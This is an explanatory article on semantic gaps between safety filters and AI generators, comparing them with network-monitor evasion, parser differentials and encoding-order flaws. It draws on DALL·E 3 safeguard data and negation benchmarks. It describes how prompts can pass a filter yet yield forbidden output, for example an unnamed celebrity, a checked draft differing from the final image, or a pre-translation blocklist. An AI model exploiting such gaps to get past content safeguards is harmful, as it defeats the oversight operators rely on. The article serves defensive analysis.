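# Semantic gaps between safety filters and the generators they guard

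## What is a semantic gap between a filter and a generator?

In an AI product, a semantic gap is a difference between how a safety filter interprets an input and what the generator does with it. The generator produces the final text, image, sound or action. The safety filter reads some version of the request or the result and allows, blocks or changes it. When the two interpretations differ, a request that leads to a forbidden picture can look harmless when the filter checks it.

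Such gaps arise because many AI products are pipelines, in which several models and programs each pass their output to the next. A pipeline is also called a compound AI system, which AIhub's *The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems* (2024) defines as one that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", including repeated calls to models, search components and external tools. Conventional software has a closely related problem called a parser differential, in which two programs interpret the same input differently.

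### The parts of a pipeline

In a small service that generates pictures, a user types a request, and a rewriter, usually a language model, turns it into a more detailed prompt. A filter reads some piece of text and decides whether the process may continue. The generator draws a picture from the prompt it receives, and the service shows that picture to the user.

In prompt rewriting, a model called the rewriter replaces the user's prompt with its own version, which then goes to the generator. OpenAI's *Image generation*, a documentation page for developers, gives a harmless example in which the user asks for a gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf. The wording leaves it slightly unclear which animal has the scarf. The revised prompt puts it on the otter and adds that both animals are cute and the style is heartwarming.

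An intermediate representation is any version of the request made inside the pipeline, such as a rewritten prompt, caption, transcript, summary or tool call (an instruction a model sends to another program). OpenAI's safety models for its video generator Sora 2 check prompts, video frames, audio transcripts and written scene descriptions, so a single video can reach the filters in several forms.

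The crudest filter is a list of banned words. A guard model is a filter that is itself a trained model, usually smaller than the generator. Most defences for image generators run before or after the picture is generated, according to *GuardPaint* (2026), which proposes a check that runs while the picture is forming. One product can have several filters. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, and a monitor that checks both the text and images that go in and the picture that comes out.

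A model can also refuse a request itself. Google's image service distinguishes a refusal, in which the model usually replies in text that it cannot make the image, from a filter block, which returns a code.

### Why products have several stages

Image services rewrite prompts partly because people write short ones and image models do better with long ones. Google's *Use prompt rewriter*, a page for its now deprecated Imagen models, recommends rewriting because added detail gives better images, and warns that turning it off may make the image worse and less like what the user asked for.

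A system may also use separate models to handle different modalities, or kinds of data. In OpenAI's longer developer guide, also titled *Image generation*, one model holds a conversation with a user who wants a picture, and a separately named model draws it. Tools add further stages. The thinking mode described in OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) can search the web and reason about a request before drawing begins.

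Limits on computing power shape the filters in particular, because careful checking uses a lot of it. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that safety reasoning used up to 16% of computing power in some launches. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, OpenAI therefore runs small, fast classifiers first, and a slower reasoning model reviews only what they flag.

Filters remain even when the stages are merged. In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation directly into its GPT-4o chat model, whereas its earlier products had called a separate image model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) still lists one filter that blocks prompts after the chat model has called the image tool, and another that blocks finished images. A filter outside the generator still has to interpret the prompt or image, and its interpretation can differ from the generator's.

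### A picture service that forbids public figures

Companies have different rules on likenesses of real public figures. OpenAI stopped blocking adult public figures outright in 2025 and let them opt out instead, while Google's image service has a "Celebrity" filter with separate codes for the prompt and the output image. Suppose the imaginary service strictly bans such likenesses, and its only filter checks the prompt for names.

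A user asks an image generator for a famous singer on a stadium stage. The filter passes the prompt because it names nobody. But the generator learned to draw from captioned photographs in which the words "famous singer" go with particular faces. It draws a person any fan would recognise, though the user may not have had anyone in mind.

OpenAI encountered this problem in 2023 while testing an early version of its image generator DALL·E 3. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) reports that an analysis of more than 100,000 requests from a trial found about 3,500 images containing public figures, and that the generator occasionally drew public figures whom the request had not named. OpenAI extended its refusals and its blocklist, and added a classifier that examines the finished image, which is the only one of these measures that can detect a public figure the prompt did not mention.

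A text filter can also flag a prompt that produces a safe picture. To train a classifier for sexually suggestive images, OpenAI at first labelled each training image by running a text filter on its prompt, assuming that pictures would match their prompts closely. They often did not, so safe pictures could be labelled as suggestive, and the wrong labels damaged the classifier. After OpenAI corrected labels with a tool that analyses the image itself, the classifier's score on images from the trial rose from 73.9 to 81.1, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. This is decent evidence that checking the prompt is a poor substitute for checking the picture, at least for this kind of content and the models of that year.

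### The gap in notation

Given a user's request x, the filter judges one version of it, r(x), and the generator acts on a possibly different version, g(x). For the pipeline to be safe, the filter must judge r(x) harmless only when the result of g(x) is harmless. The pipeline has a semantic gap when this condition fails because the filter and the generator interpreted x differently.

The condition depends on the user's words, x, only through r and g. A filter could interpret x perfectly and still fail if the generator never acts on x.

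Better training cannot fix every error a filter makes. Suppose the filter receives the same input for two requests, x and y, so that r(x) = r(y), but the generator makes a harmless picture from g(x) and a forbidden one from g(y). The filter must give both requests the same verdict, so it gets one of them wrong however well it is trained. The only fix is to change r so that the filter reads something else.

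A filter that checks a prompt before the image is generated can only predict the result, because prompt rewriting and image generation can both vary between runs. Google's page on prompt rewriting shows one request, for a raccoon in formal clothes painted in the style of Van Gogh, that produced two different rewritten prompts, one with a tuxedo and the other with a dapper suit. The same prompt can also yield different faces each time the generator runs. "Harmless" at the filtering stage can therefore only mean that a forbidden result is sufficiently unlikely.

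### Three causes

The filter may read a different version of the request than the generator does. xAI's developer guide *Image Generation Tool* gives a harmless example. A user asks the chat model Grok to find out which team won the most recent football World Cup and then make a celebratory poster for that team. Grok searches the web for the winner and writes the image prompt itself. The user's message doesn't name the team. In the picture service, a filter on the user's message would likewise miss any name added to the prompt later. Here r(x) and g(x) are different texts, and moving the filter closer to the generator helps.

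Moving the filter does not help when it already receives the same prompt as the generator but is less able to interpret it. Given "a famous singer on a stadium stage", the generator associates the words with a particular face, while the filter only checks them against a list of names and finds no match. A guard model would do better than a list, but OpenAI says smaller classifiers have difficulty with highly nuanced subjects. The service then needs a more capable filter or one that checks the generated image.

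Sometimes the filter checks only part of what the generator uses. If a user attaches a photograph and asks the service to "put this man in a space suit", a text-only filter checks the harmless sentence but not the face in the photograph. This can happen in more places with software agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling other programs. Microsoft's documentation for Foundry, its platform for building AI applications, lists four "intervention points" where a check can run: the user's input, a tool call, the tool's response and the final output. In one of its examples, an agent's filter for violent content scans the user's input and the final output but not the tool calls or responses. Microsoft documents this as expected behaviour, so a gap like this may come from a setting someone left off rather than a malfunction.

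### How a gap differs from an ordinary mistake

A filter can miss a prohibited request even when there is no semantic gap. Suppose a user asks for a portrait of the mayor of a small town, by name. The filter and the generator both take the name to mean that mayor. The service's policy counts every elected official as a public figure, but the filter learned the rule from examples full of presidents and film stars, so it lets the request through. This is an ordinary classifier error, because the filter understood the input as the generator did but misjudged the policy.

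Errors like this are easy to make because of how engineers build most filters. OpenAI explains in its introduction to gpt-oss-safeguard that a traditional classifier is never given the written policy. It has to infer the rule from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. The gpt-oss-safeguard models take the policy as text along with the content to judge, so a developer can rewrite the rule without retraining anything. But OpenAI also found that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform these models.

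The two kinds of failure can be separated by imagining that the filter receives everything the generator received, along with a description of what the picture will show. If the filter would then block the request, the original miss came from a semantic gap. If it would still allow the request involving the mayor, the problem is how it interprets the policy, and better labels or a clearer rule would help, but moving the filter elsewhere in the pipeline would not. A miss can also have both causes, as when a filter fails to predict that the picture will show the singer's face and also has only a vague rule about lookalikes.

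### Recall and over-refusal

Two numbers describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of truly violating cases it catches, and over-refusal is how often it blocks or refuses requests that the policy allows.

Suppose the picture service receives 1,000 requests, of which 50 would produce the likeness of a real public figure. The filter blocks 40 of those 50, so its recall is 80%. It also blocks 19 of the 950 permitted requests, an over-refusal rate of 2%. After the engineers make the filter stricter, it blocks 45 of the 50, which raises its recall to 90%, but it also blocks 95 permitted requests, which raises its over-refusal rate to 10%.

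The last five violations all ask for a famous performer without giving a name. Imagine that 200 of the 1,000 requests do this, that nothing in their wording separates those five from the rest, and that the filter has so far passed all of them. A filter that checks only text can catch the five by refusing all 200, but it would then block another 195 permitted pictures, about a fifth of all the permitted requests. A filter that checks the finished pictures might catch the five and leave the others alone. More training can correct ordinary errors in a way that raises recall and reduces over-refusals at once, but when the errors come from a semantic gap, engineers can raise recall only by accepting more over-refusals until they change the filter's input.

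Developers face the same trade-off. OpenAI built an automated test for GPT-4o's image generation from thousands of adversarial conversations written by outside testers. With only the blocks on prompts and images, the system scored 0.955 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.941 for avoiding over-refusal. When the chat model could also refuse, the first score rose to 0.971 and the second fell to 0.856. On prompts chosen to resemble everyday use, letting the chat model refuse changed little, with the safety score rising from 0.929 to 0.932 and the over-refusal score falling from 0.996 to 0.993. The amount of over-refusal that stricter safeguards add thus depends heavily on who is using the system, and adversarial testing probably overstates what ordinary users would notice.

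Even low failure rates matter when generators produce so many images. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports 4 billion images a week across the company's products. If one in every 100,000 of those broke the rules and passed every check, 40,000 such images would reach users each week.

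## What does computer security know about two programs reading one input differently?

Security engineers met the same problem in the 1990s with network intrusion detection systems. These systems, or monitors, copy the traffic on its way to a company's machines and search the copies for suspicious patterns. The monitor corresponds to the safety filter, and the machine that receives the traffic corresponds to the generator.

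### Monitors that misread traffic

Computers send data over a network in small packets, and the receiving machine puts the packets back together. A monitor has to repeat this work on its own copies. Ptacek and Newsham (1998) pointed out in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service* that the monitor has to predict what the receiving machine will do, and that the packets alone don't contain enough information for that. Most operating systems discard a packet with a faulty checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damage, but some older ones might accept it. A machine that has run out of memory drops packets it would normally keep, and the monitor can't detect this from the traffic. Ptacek and Newsham tested four products and got every one to reconstruct traffic differently from the machine it protected.

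Three years later, Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, separated the causes. Sometimes a monitor lacks the code to analyse part of a protocol (the rules by which machines exchange data), and more diligent programming can fix that. But more programming doesn't help if operating systems treat the same packets differently and the monitor has no record of which system the recipient runs, or if a packet may expire on the way and the monitor has no map of the route. In both cases the monitor receives the same packets whatever the recipient ends up reading, so it must sometimes be wrong. The picture service has the same problem when r(x) = r(y).

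Suppose two packets are both labeled as containing the day of a meeting, but one contains "Tuesday" and the other "Thursday". Some operating systems keep the first to arrive, and others keep the second. Protocol specifications often leave such rare cases undefined, so neither behavior is clearly wrong.

### Cleaning the traffic first

Handley, Paxson and Kreibich proposed a traffic normalizer, a machine that removes the ambiguity from incoming traffic before it reaches the monitor or the recipient. The normalizer records the contents of the "Tuesday" packet and sends the packet on. When the conflicting packet arrives, the normalizer replaces "Thursday" with "Tuesday" and forwards only the altered version. The monitor and the recipient both get "Tuesday" twice, so it doesn't matter which copy the recipient uses, and the normalizer doesn't have to work out which day the sender meant.

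To find the ambiguities, Handley and colleagues went through the packet headers field by field and asked what a recipient might do with unusual values. They arrived at more than 70 normalizations. Some, such as setting unused padding bytes to zero, guard against no known attack. Their program processed about 100,000 packets a second on a PC that cost under $1,000, which they judged fast enough for a busy 100-megabit connection.

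The normalizer's position also changes what happens when it breaks. A monitor only reads a copy of the traffic, so if it crashes, the traffic keeps flowing unexamined, which engineers call failing open. A normalizer can fail closed, meaning that traffic stops until someone repairs the normalizer. That is safer, but an attacker who can overload the normalizer may be able to cut off legitimate users.

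Cleaning can interfere with legitimate traffic even when it works as intended. Every packet carries a counter that limits how many routers it may pass through. Raising a low counter ensures that the packet the monitor sees also reaches the recipient, but it breaks traceroute, a common tool for mapping a packet's route, which depends on low counters. Another normalization removes an option that fast long-distance connections need for good performance. Handley and colleagues left such decisions to each site and warned that people tend to undervalue what they give up for a short-term gain in security.

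They also considered letting the monitor follow every possible interpretation at once. This works when there are only a few interpretations, for instance when either of two keys might delete a character. But if each packet can be read in two ways, ten packets produce 1,024 combinations.

Normalization can't remove every ambiguity, because the meaning of some text depends on the program that finally uses it. For example, TCP, the internet's main transport protocol, lets a sender mark one character as urgent. If the sender transmits "robot" with the "b" marked, the receiving program gets either "robot" or "root", depending on one of its own settings. Both results are valid, and the normalizer has no access to the setting. Handley and colleagues thought this case harmless in practice, because every protocol they knew of keeps one setting for the whole connection and a monitor can easily follow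 two possibilities.

### Certificates with more than one name

The same kind of disagreement turned up in the system that lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a site's name, then signs a certificate containing that name. The browser extracts the name from the certificate and compares it with the address the user wanted. The authority's check is useful only if the authority and the browser extract the same name.

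*PKI Layer Cake* (Kaminsky, Sassaman and Patterson, 2009) reports that programs often interpreted the same certificate, in the standard X.509 format, differently. For example, a certificate could hold several names, and widely used software libraries disagreed about which counted. An authority could therefore approve one name while a browser accepted the certificate for another.

It was also unclear who should fix this. Kaminsky and colleagues described the problem as "smeared across" the makers of software libraries, browser makers and certificate authorities. Their table of remedies assigned definite work on the naming problems to the library makers, but put "possibly" beside the other two groups. A certificate authority could have protected itself by normalizing, that is, by writing a new certificate with only the one name it had checked, in the plainest possible encoding.

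A parser is the part of a program that works out the structure of its input. When two parsers read the same input differently, the disagreement is called a parser differential. Ali and Smith, in *A Survey of Parser Differential Anti-Patterns*, explain that developers find these hard to detect because each component may appear free of bugs when tested alone. To compare two parsers, engineers must also separate them from large programs and then show that they are equivalent, and both steps are difficult.

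### Language-theoretic security

Patterson had by then spent several years on a more general remedy, language-theoretic security (LangSec), which she and Robert Hansen introduced in 2005 and she and Sassaman developed further from 2011. LangSec treats the inputs a program accepts as a language, even if nobody has written down its grammar. Under this approach, developers write the grammar down and build programs that check the whole input against it before acting on any part.

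If a form accepts anything that looks like a date, one program may store "5/12/26" as 5 December and another as 12 May. A LangSec developer would define the input language as four digits for the year, two for the month and two for the day, separated by hyphens. The form would then accept "2026-12-05" and reject "5/12/26" without guessing which date it means, though some users will find this annoying.

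*The Seven Turrets of Babel*, by Momot, Bratus and colleagues, traces input-handling bugs to two patterns. One is insufficient recognition, where the checking code is too weak to confirm what the rest of the program assumes about its input. The other is the parser differential, where two programs read the same input differently. A strict shared grammar helps with both.

LangSec also asks developers to keep the input language simple, because that makes it easier to prove that two parsers agree. A program needs almost no memory to recognise a date, but it needs more for messages with nested brackets because it has to track which brackets are still open. Many such languages are deterministic context-free languages. A simple machine can recognise these from left to right, and each has a grammar that gives every valid input exactly one structure. Looser grammars can be ambiguous. If a grammar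 for arithmetic doesn't specify how to group subtractions, "8 − 3 − 2" can mean (8 − 3) − 2, which is 3, or 8 − (3 − 2), which is 7. Two parsers could both follow the grammar and give different answers. No algorithm can always determine whether two arbitrary context-free grammars describe the same language.

### Three entries in a catalogue of flaws

The non-profit MITRE runs the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of recurring flaws in software and hardware. Three of its entries describe mistakes that can also occur in an AI pipeline.

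The broadest term is "interpretation conflict". MITRE's *CWE-436* defines it as product A handling inputs or steps differently from product B, and acting wrongly because it misunderstands B's state. The entry uses Ptacek and Newsham's monitors as an example, and adds that the flaw generally occurs in proxies, firewalls, anti-virus software and other intermediaries. MITRE classifies it as an improper interaction between "correctly-behaving entities", which fits Ali and Smith's observation about components that look fine alone. By October 2026, the entry also had a subclass for parser differentials.

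Another entry concerns order. A program makes this mistake if it validates an input first and canonicalizes it afterwards, where canonicalizing means converting the input to one standard form. Imagine a school website with a page titled "staff only" and a filter that hides the page from visitors. Web addresses cannot contain spaces, so browsers write a space as "%20". A parent clicks an old link to the page:

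1. The browser requests "staff%20only".
2. The filter compares "staff%20only" with the forbidden title "staff only", finds that they differ, and lets the request through.
3. The server decodes "%20" into a space and displays the page "staff only".

The parent did nothing unusual, and the filter compared the strings correctly, but it checked the encoded string instead of the decoded one. In the earlier notation, r(x) is "staff%20only" and g(x) is "staff only". Swapping steps 2 and 3, so that the server decodes the string before the filter checks it, fixes the error without changing the filter's rule.

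MITRE recommends this remedy in *CWE-180*, which tells developers to decode and canonicalize an input before validating it, and never to decode the same input twice. A second decoding can change the input after the filter has approved it. Suppose the school's computing teacher titles a public page about web addresses "staff%20only", with the percent sign as part of the title. A browser encodes the percent sign as "%25" and requests "staff%2520only". The server decodes this once and gets the teacher's title, which the filter rightly allows. But if a later component decodes it again, the title becomes "staff only" and the visitor gets the staff page.

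Programmers still make this mistake. GCVE's *CWE-436*, a vulnerability database page, lists 289 vulnerabilities under interpretation conflict. In one from September 2026, a library that handles web and email links decoded field names only after comparing them with a list of reserved names.

The last of the three entries, MITRE's *CWE-367*, describes a program that checks a resource and then uses it, although the resource can change in between. Engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. For example, a program might check that a user is allowed to edit the file called "report" and then open "report" for editing. If someone has put a different file under that name in the meantime, the program opens a file it never checked. The best fix is to lock the file before the check, so that the program uses the same file it checked. Where a lock isn't possible, MITRE suggests shortening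 the interval between check and use, and checking again afterwards. Its most basic advice is to drop the early check, since checking something that can still change creates a false sense of security.

### What carries over to AI pipelines

The rule about order applies almost unchanged to AI pipelines, which have many steps that resemble decoding, such as translating a request, transcribing speech or extracting the text of an office document. Suppose the picture service has a list of celebrities' names in English spelling and translates Japanese requests into English before drawing. A filter that runs before the translation compares Japanese characters with Latin letters and never finds a match. After the translation, the same list can catch most of the names.

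Normalization also has a counterpart, which is to give the generator only the version of the request that the filter judged. This may be easy when the request is all text. It is harder when a user attaches a photograph of a man and asks the service to put him in a space suit. The service could turn the photograph into a caption, such as "a man with short grey hair", check the caption, and send it to the generator instead of the photograph. But the generator would then have no face to copy, so the user would get a picture of a stranger. Like the network tool that stopped working after normalization, the request depended on information that captioning removed.

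A pipeline should use the same copy of the content that its filter checked. If an agent's filter approves a web page, the agent should work from the saved copy, because the page may be different when it loads again. Unlike reopening a file, rerunning a generator on the same prompt can produce something different. If the picture service draws a small draft, checks it, and then draws a large version from the same prompt, the large picture is a new one and may contain a different face. The service has then checked a picture that the user never receives. Enlarging the approved draft would be safer, although an enlargement model that invents detail could still change the face.

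### Where the analogy breaks down

A normalizer makes r(x) and g(x) the same string. This solves most of the problem for network traffic, since the packets that remain have one meaning under the protocol. It may help the picture service very little, because the filter and the generator already receive exactly the same prompt about the famous singer and still interpret it differently.

Natural language has no canonical form that would remove this difference. A published rule converts "%20" into a space, so every correct program gets the same result. No such rule converts "a chart-topping vocalist" and "that singer everyone knows" into a standard phrase, or determines whether either refers to a particular person. The service could ask a language model to rewrite all requests in a uniform style, but the model would have to interpret each request and could add or lose meaning.

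There is also no specification that defines what a prompt means. When two certificate libraries interpret the same certificate differently, engineers can check the standard and amend it if it is vague, but nobody can amend English so that "famous singer" always or never means a real person.

Language models also receive instructions and data through one channel, as telephone networks once did. The networks sent control tones along the same path as voices, so callers could operate the switches by making the tones themselves. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* recounts that AT&T could change the tones or try to keep them secret, but could not fix the general problem until it redesigned its switches to put commands and voices on separate channels. The new system became a standard in the 1980s.

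Commands and text are hard to separate in ordinary language, even when everyone is honest. CERT.at (2025), Austria's computer emergency response team, gives the example of someone dictating the manual for a dictation system. When the speaker dictates the manual's explanation of the command "delete last word", the system should type the phrase. A moment later, the speaker may say the same three words to delete a word. The two uses sound identical and differ only in the speaker's purpose.

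Finally, generators are probabilistic. A conventional parser normally gives the same result every time, so an engineer who finds a disagreement can reproduce it, fix it and add a permanent test for it. A generator's results vary between runs, so one good result doesn't guarantee the next. Developers can only measure how often a forbidden face appears and try to lower the rate. It is also infeasible to follow every interpretation at once, as a monitor can with "robot" and "root", when one prompt can lead to millions of different pictures.

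### Making part of the language formal

Some of the traffic inside an AI pipeline is much more regular than English. *AI Security is a LangSec Problem*, a 2025 workshop paper by von Hippel and Miyazono, bases its case on structured outputs and tool use. A structured output is a model's answer in a fixed format that a program can parse, such as a record with a name and an age. A tool call is also text in a fixed format. Maitai, a company that routes requests to language models, found that about 21.2% of its customers' requests involved structured outputs and 32.7% involved tool calls, with little overlap. So about half of this traffic contained text with a fixed grammar.

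Developers often handle it carelessly, in the view of von Hippel and Miyazono. They write parsers piece by piece as customers ask for features, and run them inside the main application with no isolation. Tools often run on the same server as everything else. The paper recommends three remedies:

- Developers can write strict type contracts, which reject any output that doesn't match its declared format. One existing technique goes further and prevents the model from producing anything outside a given formal language.
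- AI systems might prove that their own outputs are correct.
- Where proofs and rules are too difficult, developers can run tools in a sandbox, for example on a temporary copy of a database.

The evidence about industry practice is thin. It comes from a survey of only five startup founders, and the paper describes the results as anecdotal. The paper's argument about fixed formats doesn't depend on the survey, and it seems right. A rule such as "this tool never deletes data" applies to commands with defined effects, and a program can enforce it without understanding English.

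The title is still too broad if it refers to AI security in general. Suppose a chat model calls the image tool with a record containing one field, "prompt", and the text "a famous singer on a stadium stage". A type contract can confirm that the field exists and contains text, but it can't determine whose face will appear. The call is well formed, and the semantic gap is in the meaning of the prompt's text.

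*CBCL* (O'Connor, 2026) extends the formal approach to a complete language for software agents. The initials stand for Common Business Communication Language, a name the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed in 1982. Every CBCL message has a strict structure of nested brackets and begins with a defined message type. The eight core types include "tell", "ask" and "reply". Agents can add vocabularies called dialects and teach them to one another with ordinary CBCL messages. In a logistics dialect, for example, a short "track-shipment" message expands into a longer "tell" message addressed to a tracking service.

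New vocabulary could easily make the language too complex to check, so a receiving agent installs a dialect only if it obeys three rules. No definition may refer to itself, directly or through other definitions, because it might then expand forever. Each dialect must declare resource limits, including at most 64 levels of nesting and 8,192 characters of expanded text. No dialect may redefine the eight core types.

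These rules keep the language in the deterministic context-free class however many dialects an agent installs, as long as each has a unique name. O'Connor proved this in Lean, a computer proof checker, as part of a set of 176 theorems. Other theorems show that the parser accepts every message the grammar allows and nothing else. Two programs that implement the grammar correctly must therefore find the same structure in every message. O'Connor also tests his faster everyday parser against the proven one to look for differentials. The checks take very little time, and a simple message takes less than 400 nanoseconds.

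AI assistants helped with the proofs. In 2025 von Hippel and Miyazono had still called it an open question whether AI systems could consistently prove nontrivial theorems about software. Such formal proofs are becoming easier to produce, which makes LangSec methods more practical than when Patterson and Sassaman proposed them.

To keep these guarantees, a dialect must leave out many ordinary operations. It cannot total the items on an invoice, because that requires repeating a step over a list of any length. It also cannot flatten a list nested to any depth, calculate a checksum from other fields, or confirm that a reply belongs to an earlier conversation. Agents that need these functions must perform them in normal program code, which CBCL's proofs do not cover. O'Connor accepts this limit deliberately, because each added capability would give attackers more to exploit.

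He argues that natural language, by contrast, cannot guarantee that two agents interpret a message identically, and that no algorithm can correctly decide for every message whether it will cause harm. This is a good reason not to expect a perfect filter, but filters can still be useful, because an algorithm that must sometimes fail can be right nearly all the time.

CBCL guarantees that agents agree on a message's structure, but not on its meaning. Dialect authors can attach examples of what a message should expand into, and a receiving agent can test its own software against them. These tests catch many mistakes in the definitions, but cannot show that two agents mean the same thing by "priority". Similarly, one of O'Connor's sample messages to an agent called Bob contains the quoted string "The meeting is at 3pm". Any correct parser will extract exactly those words, but Bob may still miss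 the meeting if he is in another time zone.

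## What changes when a model rewrites the prompt on its way to the generator?

Like the traffic normalizer of Handley and colleagues, a prompt rewriter sits between the sender and the recipient and changes what passes through. Engineers can work out in advance what a normalizer will do to any packet because it follows fixed rules, but a rewriter is a language model and may add a detail nobody asked for or drop one that a filter needed.

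### The five safeguards of DALL·E 3

Few products with a rewriter have documentation as full as that of DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator of 2023. In ChatGPT, the user wrote to the language model GPT-4, which composed a prompt, and DALL·E 3 drew a picture from that prompt. OpenAI listed five safeguards around this process:

1. ChatGPT could refuse to write an image prompt. Its decision rested on the conversation, including the user's own words.
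2. Prompt classifiers, such as OpenAI's existing moderation service, read the messages between ChatGPT and the user. A violation led to a refusal.
3. Blocklists held forbidden terms in several categories. They matched text, but OpenAI does not specify whether this was the user's text or the rewritten prompt.
4. In the prompt transformation, ChatGPT read the user's text and wrote the version for DALL·E 3. It took out the names of public figures, described branded objects generically and gave specific attributes to people the user had left vague.
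5. Image classifiers examined the finished picture and could block it.

The classifiers in the second step thus checked the conversation, while the generator received a rewritten prompt that could differ considerably from it. If the rewriter introduced something forbidden, the image classifiers could catch it, and the blocklists might too.

Microsoft offered DALL·E 3 through its Azure cloud service, with a different order of steps, until it retired the model in March 2026. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a language model first revised the prompt, and the content filter then evaluated the prompt and, where applicable, the picture. Developers could not turn the revision off, but each response included the revised text. In one example, "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline" became a paragraph with a setting sun, the Space Needle and the snow-covered peak of Mount Rainier.

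OpenAI also tested how its safeguards worked together by running 500 prompts from its early trial, all likely to produce public figures, through the launch version. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them. The image component refused another 29.0%, for instance because a classifier flagged the picture. About 0.7% produced a public figure, and the rest produced pictures without one. Later checks therefore stopped about 44% of the requests that ChatGPT had let through.

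### What the rewriter took out and put in

A generator can still draw a public figure after a rewrite removes the person's name from the prompt. In one of OpenAI's examples, the original prompt described LeBron James as a jockey, and the rewritten prompt replaced his name with "a professional basketball player". OpenAI used this pair to illustrate how the early model sometimes drew public figures whom nobody had explicitly requested. Public figures, named or not, turned up in less than 2.6% of the trial requests.

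Replacing a person's name with a job description widens the gap for a filter that reads only the final prompt. A simple blocklist would have matched the name in the user's prompt but finds no match in the rewritten one, although the generator may draw the same face. The conventional software rule of canonicalizing input before checking it assumes that the conversion preserves whatever the check is looking for. Decoding "%20" as a space meets that assumption, but this kind of rewriting removes the name that the blocklist would match.

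The rewriter also added details to prompts. DALL·E 3 tended to draw people who looked white, young and female, so OpenAI had ChatGPT specify more varied people when a prompt described them vaguely. A single added word could change more than intended. Adding "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading a newspaper in a park changed both the man's ethnicity and the blurred scenery behind him.

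Sometimes the rewriter added people who didn't belong in the scene. One prompt described tiny potato kings in a palace built of golden potatoes, and the rewritten version placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. The change was harmless, but a filter that had approved the user's prompt would have approved a picture with no humans in it.

OpenAI tried a second rewriting pass to make prompts follow its guidelines more closely. When a small, specially trained model did this pass, the score on OpenAI's test rose from 64.0 to 77.1. OpenAI launched without the second pass, citing delay, performance and user experience.

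### Prompts make poor labels for pictures

OpenAI's testers found that innocuous words can stand for restricted visual content. OpenAI treated this as a weakness of prompt classifiers and a reason to use several layers of checks. In the early version, harmless prompts about ordinary scenes could also produce suggestive pictures. In both cases the prompt is a poor predictor of the picture, and this caused trouble even for the classifier that looked only at pictures.

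The trouble came from the training labels that a text filter had assigned from the prompts. After OpenAI corrected those labels, the classifier's area under the curve (AUC) on trial pictures rose from 73.9 to 81.1. AUC is the chance, in percent, that a classifier scores a randomly chosen violating picture higher than a randomly chosen permitted one. The classifier therefore misordered about 26 in every 100 such pairs before the correction and about 19 after it.

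OpenAI corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores images. Its yes-or-no verdicts were unreliable for this purpose, so OpenAI staff checked 1,024 pictures by hand to find a better cut-off, then relabelled the rest automatically. Recall on the trial pictures rose from 83.0% to 89.8%, and false alarms on another test set fell from 16.9% to 9.6%, so the old labels had been causing both missed images and false alarms. A semantic gap can therefore enter a filter through its training data, because an image classifier trained on prompt-based labels learns the text filter's errors even though it never reads a prompt.

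Two further changes helped with images in which only a small area broke the rules. OpenAI pasted small violating patches into harmless images, and harmless patches into others so that the classifier could not rely on signs of pasting. It also found that the classifier had been checking only a central square of each image. Checking three overlapping areas instead raised recall from 64.1% to 78.1% on 64 difficult images.

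### One sentence, two readings

A rewriter and an image model can interpret the same sentence differently because they learned language in different ways. The rewriter is a language model, trained on many kinds of text. An image model usually relies on a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that guide image generation. One widely used encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions.

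In OpenAI's tests of DALL·E 3, one prompt described a woman playing the violin beside an Asian man with a guitar. "Asian" applied only to the man, but the violinist tended to come out Asian too. The word "African" in the same place did not have this effect.

Negation gives a clearer measure of the difference, because it can reverse the meaning of a sentence while leaving most of the words alone. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, built a test called NegBench with about 79,000 examples. In one part, a model has to choose the correct caption for a picture from four options. Suppose the picture shows a dog on a sofa, and the options are:

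- "This image includes a cat."
- "This image does not include a dog."
- "This image includes a cat but not a dog."
- "This image does not include a cat."

The last is correct, but a model that only matches nouns to objects will favour the second, because it mentions only a dog. CLIP made this kind of mistake very often. On one set of photographs, it chose correctly 82% of the time when the right answer was an affirmative sentence, but only 3% when it was a purely negative one. Guessing would give 25%.

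To find out why, Alhamoud and colleagues compared the embeddings of 24 affirmative and 24 negative captions for each object. In CLIP the two groups overlapped, so "a dog" and "no dog" had nearly the same embedding. In an encoder trained only on text, the groups were separate. CLIP probably confuses them because the captions it learns from describe what a picture contains and seldom mention what is missing. Larger versions of CLIP did no better, but training on millions of captions with negations raised its accuracy on another set of photographs from 39.2% to 54.4%.

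Models that answer questions about pictures also have trouble with negation. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) tested 20 of them in *NegVQA* and found that performance dropped substantially when questions contained a negation. As models grew, performance first got worse and then improved, so the weakness may shrink with scale in this family.

Recent measurements suggest that most image generators don't do much better than the picture-interpreting models in these tests. *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven image models on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". For single statements about colour, 85.0% of pictures were right when the prompt asked for the colour, and 31.3% when it excluded the colour. A picture without any cup counted as a failure in both cases.

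*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* (Gautam, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar verdict from human judges, who still saw the excluded content in 87.3% of pictures from two openly available generators, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image. On an automatic score where 1 is perfect, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 reached 0.093 and three open models averaged 0.027 on the same prompts. The score is rough, since human judges counted many more successes than it did, but it supports the view that commercial models are ahead and still far from reliable. The test did not include ChatGPT's newer image models.

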